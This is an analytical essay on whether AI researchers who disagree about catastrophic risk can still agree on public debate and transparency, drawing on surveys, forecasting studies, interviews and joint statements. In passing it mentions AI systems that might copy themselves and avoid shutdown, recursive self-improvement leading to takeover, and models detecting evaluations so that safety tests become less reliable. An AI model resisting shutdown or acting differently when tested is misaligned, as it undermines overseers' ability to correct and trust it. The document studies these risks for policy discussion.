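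### A cheap measure and an expensive one

Suppose a disaster has a chance *p* of happening and would cause a loss *L*, and some action would reduce that chance by a fraction *r*. The action prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth taking if this is more than its cost, *c*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Maya puts the chance of an AI disaster at 1% and Tom puts it at 20%. They are considering a public debate, which would remove 1% of the danger, and a long pause in AI development, which would remove 10% of it.

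| Action | Cost | Expected benefit if *p* is 1% (Maya) | Expected benefit if *p* is 20% (Tom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public debate | 0.001% of *L* | 0.01% of *L* | 0.2% of *L* |
| Long pause | 0.5% of *L* | 0.1% of *L* | 2% of *L* |

Maya and Tom should both want the debate, since its benefits outweigh its drawbacks by ten to one for Maya and 200 to one for Tom, but only Tom should want the pause. They could argue about the pause for years even if both reason well. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* reasoned similarly when they asked for the means to slow down and left open whether to use them.

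With these numbers, the debate is worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk above 0.1%, and the pause is worthwhile for anyone who puts it above 5%. The median researcher in AI Impacts' surveys gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The researchers surveyed would therefore split over the pause, but everyone who answered 1% or more would have reason to support the debate.

If anything, the example overstates the harm of debate. If *L* is eight billion lives, then 0.001% of it is 80,000 lives, and few people think hearings and public meetings do that much harm. The assumed harm of the pause equals 40 million lives, which is conceivable if the pause greatly delayed new medicines.

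### When the argument fails

Someone who puts *p* close to zero has no reason to support a debate about extreme risks. Field cites Yann LeCun as believing that the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. If *p* were 0.01%, the debate would prevent an expected loss of 0.0001% of *L*, a tenth of its cost.

The argument also fails if the debate makes a disaster more likely, perhaps by advertising how powerful AI could be and drawing more countries into a race. If the debate raised the danger by 1% instead of lowering it by 1%, Maya would expect to lose 0.01% of *L* and Tom 0.2%, so Tom would have the stronger reason to keep quiet even though he is much more worried.

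Public debate may also lead to the long pause, which would do more harm than the debate itself. Suppose the debate does good only by creating a 10% chance of the pause. On average it still removes 1% of the danger, but it now also brings a tenth of the pause's harm, or 0.05% of *L*. Tom still expects a net benefit, but Maya doesn't, because she expects a benefit of only 0.01% of *L*. A sceptic who expects public fear to end in a bad law could oppose the debate for this reason.

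Nobody has measured how much a public debate would reduce the danger, so the arithmetic shows only that agreement on debate is possible. It doesn't show whether real experts reason like Maya and Tom.

### Forecasters who could not persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, describes a much wider gap than the one between Maya and Tom. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. It asked them to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

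The concerned group were specialists recommended by people at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and in the effective altruism community. Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting events. The sceptics' answers are therefore a poor guide to what sceptical AI practitioners think, but the study is a good test of whether discussion brings people's views closer together.

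Eight weeks of work on the project did not close the gap between the sceptics and the concerned participants. The sceptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

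The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was likely to arrive. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

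Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group was about timing. When the institute asked how likely a broader set of harms was over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

Several sceptics also regarded their own estimates as alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought policy should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. That goes too far as a general rule, since it holds only for measures that would be worthwhile even at 1%. But this sceptic would probably agree with Maya about the debate.

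The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% is only just above the 0.1% at which the debate in the example becomes worthwhile, so a slightly more expensive debate would not be worthwhile on that estimate. For people this sceptical, the case for a debate about extinction depends heavily on what they think it would cost.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full account of the study, that six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates of the danger during the project. Three of the six said one reason was that AI risk had begun getting more attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out. Three people are very few, but they evidently believed that attention makes a disaster less likely, as supporters of a public debate usually assume.

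The two groups agreed on one sort of evidence. Theoretical arguments rarely moved the sceptics, who said real demonstrations would. Both groups would have changed their estimates if METR or a similar organisation found by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair from the two groups.

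A public debate probably won't produce agreement about the size of the risk, since 22 well-informed people couldn't reach it in two months. But a country can decide what to do without that agreement.

### Concerned about a risk that people overstate

Field's 2025 survey is better evidence about practitioners. In it, 77% of respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have thought both.

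To see why, imagine that 77 of 100 people raise their left hand and 43 raise their right. Only 23 people have their left hand down, so at least 20 of the 43 with their right hand up, and at most all 43, have both hands up.

If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 33%. But they belonged to the opposing clusters of belief that Field found, so the overlap is probably between 20% and 33%.

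This calculation assumes that everyone answered both questions. If ten of the 111 respondents had skipped the question about overstatement, for example, the minimum would fall to about 15%.

Only 17% of the survey's respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. So at least 26% thought people overstate the risks but did not agree with this criticism of safety work. They make up at least three in five of those who thought the risks were overstated.

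The clearest case is industry respondents, who were the most inclined to say that people overstate the risks but the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time, averaging 1.86 on the five-point scale. Safety researchers averaged 2.14. Both groups were too small for the difference to mean much, but industry respondents clearly didn't treat overstated risks as a reason to dismiss safety work.

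### What 25 researchers had in common

Field and colleagues found the same mix of shared concern and disagreement in interviews they conducted in 2025 and published in March 2026. Twenty of the 25 researchers ranked automated AI research among the most serious AI risks.

Their reasons help explain how they could agree. In 18 of the interviews, researchers described automated AI research as a danger that would make other dangers worse. One said, "It just speeds up other threat models." Someone who fears engineered viruses and someone who fears mass unemployment can both worry about automated AI research because it could bring either harm sooner. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people could learn to understand or control it.

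Sixteen researchers also expressed doubt at some point in their interviews that progress would become explosive, often because they expected computing power or data to run short. At least 11 must therefore have both expressed this doubt and ranked the risk among the most serious. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

They disagreed about how close it was. Of the 21 who gave a clear answer, 12 expected steady scaling to take AI to the level of human AI researchers. The others mostly expected large obstacles, such as AI's difficulty in telling good research ideas from bad ones.

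Company researchers mostly saw a clear path, while academics were more divided. Staff at frontier companies said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work and that their leaders encouraged it. They had also watched their own systems exceed earlier predictions. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and where people remember decades of broken promises about AI. One PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors and have good reason to exaggerate.

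If academics fear ridicule, some may be more worried than they let on, and they would find it hard to join a public debate about a subject they can't comfortably raise with colleagues.

The researchers split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. A former frontier company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A precise limit, such as a test score, is easy to enforce but may have little to do with the real danger, while a vague one, such as "no self-improvement", is closer to the danger but hard to enforce. A limit is useless if it comes too late, but it could block useful work if it comes too early.

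The interviewees agreed more about transparency, though it is hard to tell how much. Field and colleagues write in their summary that almost all favoured measures based on transparency, but in their detailed results they report only that five people clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, went further and wrote that the interviewees "universally agreed" on two priorities: how much the US government and the public know about AI developments, and the government's ability to forecast AI progress and build safeguards.

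These accounts are compatible, because someone can favour transparency without preferring it to red lines. But neither publication gives a count to support "universally", and the paper disclaims any consensus among AI researchers. It is safest to treat the reported agreement as the strong impression of someone who was present.

Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for their own use, and only four expected them to release it. This gave the interviewees a specific reason to care about what the public knows. Field recommends public hearings at which chief executives and senior researchers would testify under oath about self-improving AI. Such hearings would be a substantial public debate, but the interviewees did not jointly ask for them.

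### Conditions for going ahead

Experts who share a strong concern may disagree about what would relieve it. Conitzer, a computer scientist, describes an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, where most people thought that letting AI recursively improve itself was a bad idea. His working group had to specify the conditions under which going ahead would make sense. One member declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list, while the rest filled a spreadsheet with conditions.

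Some conditions were fairly practical, such as making computer systems harder to hack. Others were far more ambitious, such as a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One person wanted assurance that the AI wouldn't send out space probes to take over most of the universe, and Conitzer doesn't think this was a joke.

He suspects that some members were imagining AI much like today's but far better at hacking computers and proving theorems, while others imagined AI that runs factories and builds robots. A third possibility is AI that understands the world in ways people can't follow. Asking for our opinion would then be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Better computer security is a sensible condition in the first future but nearly irrelevant in the third.

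People who go to an AI safety event are likely to be worried about AI, so their shared scepticism is little evidence about the wider field. Their disagreement over conditions is more informative, because one would expect such a like-minded group to agree more easily. Conitzer's condition is that people first work out how to think clearly about the possible outcomes. That requires much more discussion, though he doesn't say it has to involve the public.

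Conitzer also uses a simple game to show how much the right decision depends on the assumed risk. Two companies or countries each decide whether to start a process of recursive self-improvement. Each player that starts one gains a benefit of 1, and each process does the same expected damage to both players.

| Expected damage from each process | What each player should do | Result |
|---|---|---|
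| 0.25 | Start | Both gain |
| 0.75 | Start | Both lose, though neither would have if both had held back |
| 1.5 | Hold back | Neither gains nor loses |

In the middle row, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, so both start and end up with an outcome neither wants. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The table assumes that two processes do twice the damage of one. But perhaps such processes are either always disastrous or always safe, so a second one adds no danger. With damage of 1.5, there are then two stable outcomes, one in which both players hold back and one in which both start because the other's process has already created the danger. Conitzer compares the players to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one insists on lighting them, the other might as well enjoy some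 too.

Experts who disagree about a single number in this game would therefore give opposite advice. They should all want better evidence about that number, since acting on an error in either direction would be damaging. The game also leaves out everyone else, who would share the damage without getting to choose and so have an interest in hearing the argument before anybody starts.

### A joint essay from opposite sides

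Two of the best-known opposing camps have written down what they agree on. Three of the *AI 2027* forecasters wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025) with Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity and the internet, and Nicholas Carlini, who brought them together. The article grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

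They disagreed widely about the longer term. The three forecasters' median dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that could do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply, were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

The forecasters conceded that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that the results would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

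The six writers also agreed on a good deal of policy:

- Researchers have not solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and invest in research on the problem.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test their systems regularly.
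- Governments should protect whistleblowers better and build up their own technical expertise.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

The last point matters most to the question of public debate. The writers wanted information about AI's capabilities, the rules companies try to instil in their models, safety incidents and test results to flow "quickly out of the companies and to the public". They gave oversight and coordination as the main reasons and didn't call for a debate as such, but people need this sort of information to have one.

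Some of their shared forecasts now look wrong. They expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own in early 2029. In November 2026, Conitzer wrote that AI could already come up with new research ideas, including one he had seen in economic theory. Their policy proposals don't depend on that forecast, because disclosure is useful whether progress is fast or slow.

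The two sides could want the same safeguards for today's systems but very different ones a few years later, as AI improves. The forecasters think alignment will become essential once AI is much more capable than people, because other methods of controlling it will fail. Narayanan and Kapoor trust those other methods more.

Six people can't represent a field, but the choice of these six makes the essay unusually informative. If Narayanan and the *AI 2027* forecasters can agree that the public should know about safety incidents, then experts can agree on this even when they disagree about superintelligence.

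### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) involved many more people, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writing group included Kapoor and Tom Davidson, who has modelled how an intelligence explosion might unfold. The senior advisers included Narayanan, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Conitzer and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey because of its questions.

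According to the introduction, the contributors differ on some points but all believe that "constructive and transparent scientific discourse on AI is necessary" for people to enjoy its benefits and limit its risks. This is the broadest endorsement of debate by experts who disagree about outcomes.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears because *scientific* discourse could take place entirely among scientists, even if it is transparent enough for others to follow. The report also carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, so being listed as one is much weaker evidence of agreement than signing a statement.

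The contributors dealt with their disagreements partly by recording them. They consider it plausible that by 2030 AI progress will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. On jobs, they describe the views of economists who expect new work to replace old work and of others who expect wages and employment to fall substantially.

Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. One sensible response is to take cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and public debate is among the cheapest. But they make no recommendations, so this is an inference from their work and not a conclusion they agreed on.

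Their findings provide another reason for openness. Companies have incentives to withhold important information, and pre-release safety tests have become less reliable because models more often detect that they are being tested. Since no single safeguard is dependable, developers can layer several, and society can prepare for the failures that get through. Some of that preparation, such as learning to recognise AI-generated fakes, involves the public directly.

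### Which shared points support a public debate

Experts who disagree about outcomes share quite a long list of positions, but only some of these have much to do with the public.

| Shared position | Does it support the debate claim? |
|---|---|
| Companies should tell the public about capabilities, incidents and test results | Yes, because people can't debate what they don't know about |
| Scientists should discuss AI openly | Partly, because others could follow the discussion but might not take part |
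| Governments should protect whistleblowers | Partly, if the protection covers speaking to the public |
| Outsiders should test frontier systems | Only if someone publishes the results |
| Researchers should do more safety work | No, because specialists can do it alone |
| Governments need more technical expertise | No, because officials could use it in private |
| AI shouldn't control critical systems | No, because this is a policy claim |

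The positions that support serious public debate are mostly about information. Field's interviewees and the joint essay's writers wanted the public to know more. A serious debate requires that, but publishing information doesn't guarantee one, because people may not read what a company discloses about its safety incidents.

People who disagree about outcomes may also support the same disclosure law for opposite reasons. A researcher who expects an intelligence explosion might want disclosure as an early warning, while one who thinks companies exaggerate might expect it to expose the exaggeration.

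Maya and Tom's disagreement over the pause is mostly about *p*, on which AI researchers have relevant knowledge. But the harm from a pause depends partly on how many years people would be willing to wait for better medicines in return for a given reduction in the risk of extinction, and computer scientists have no special expertise in that.
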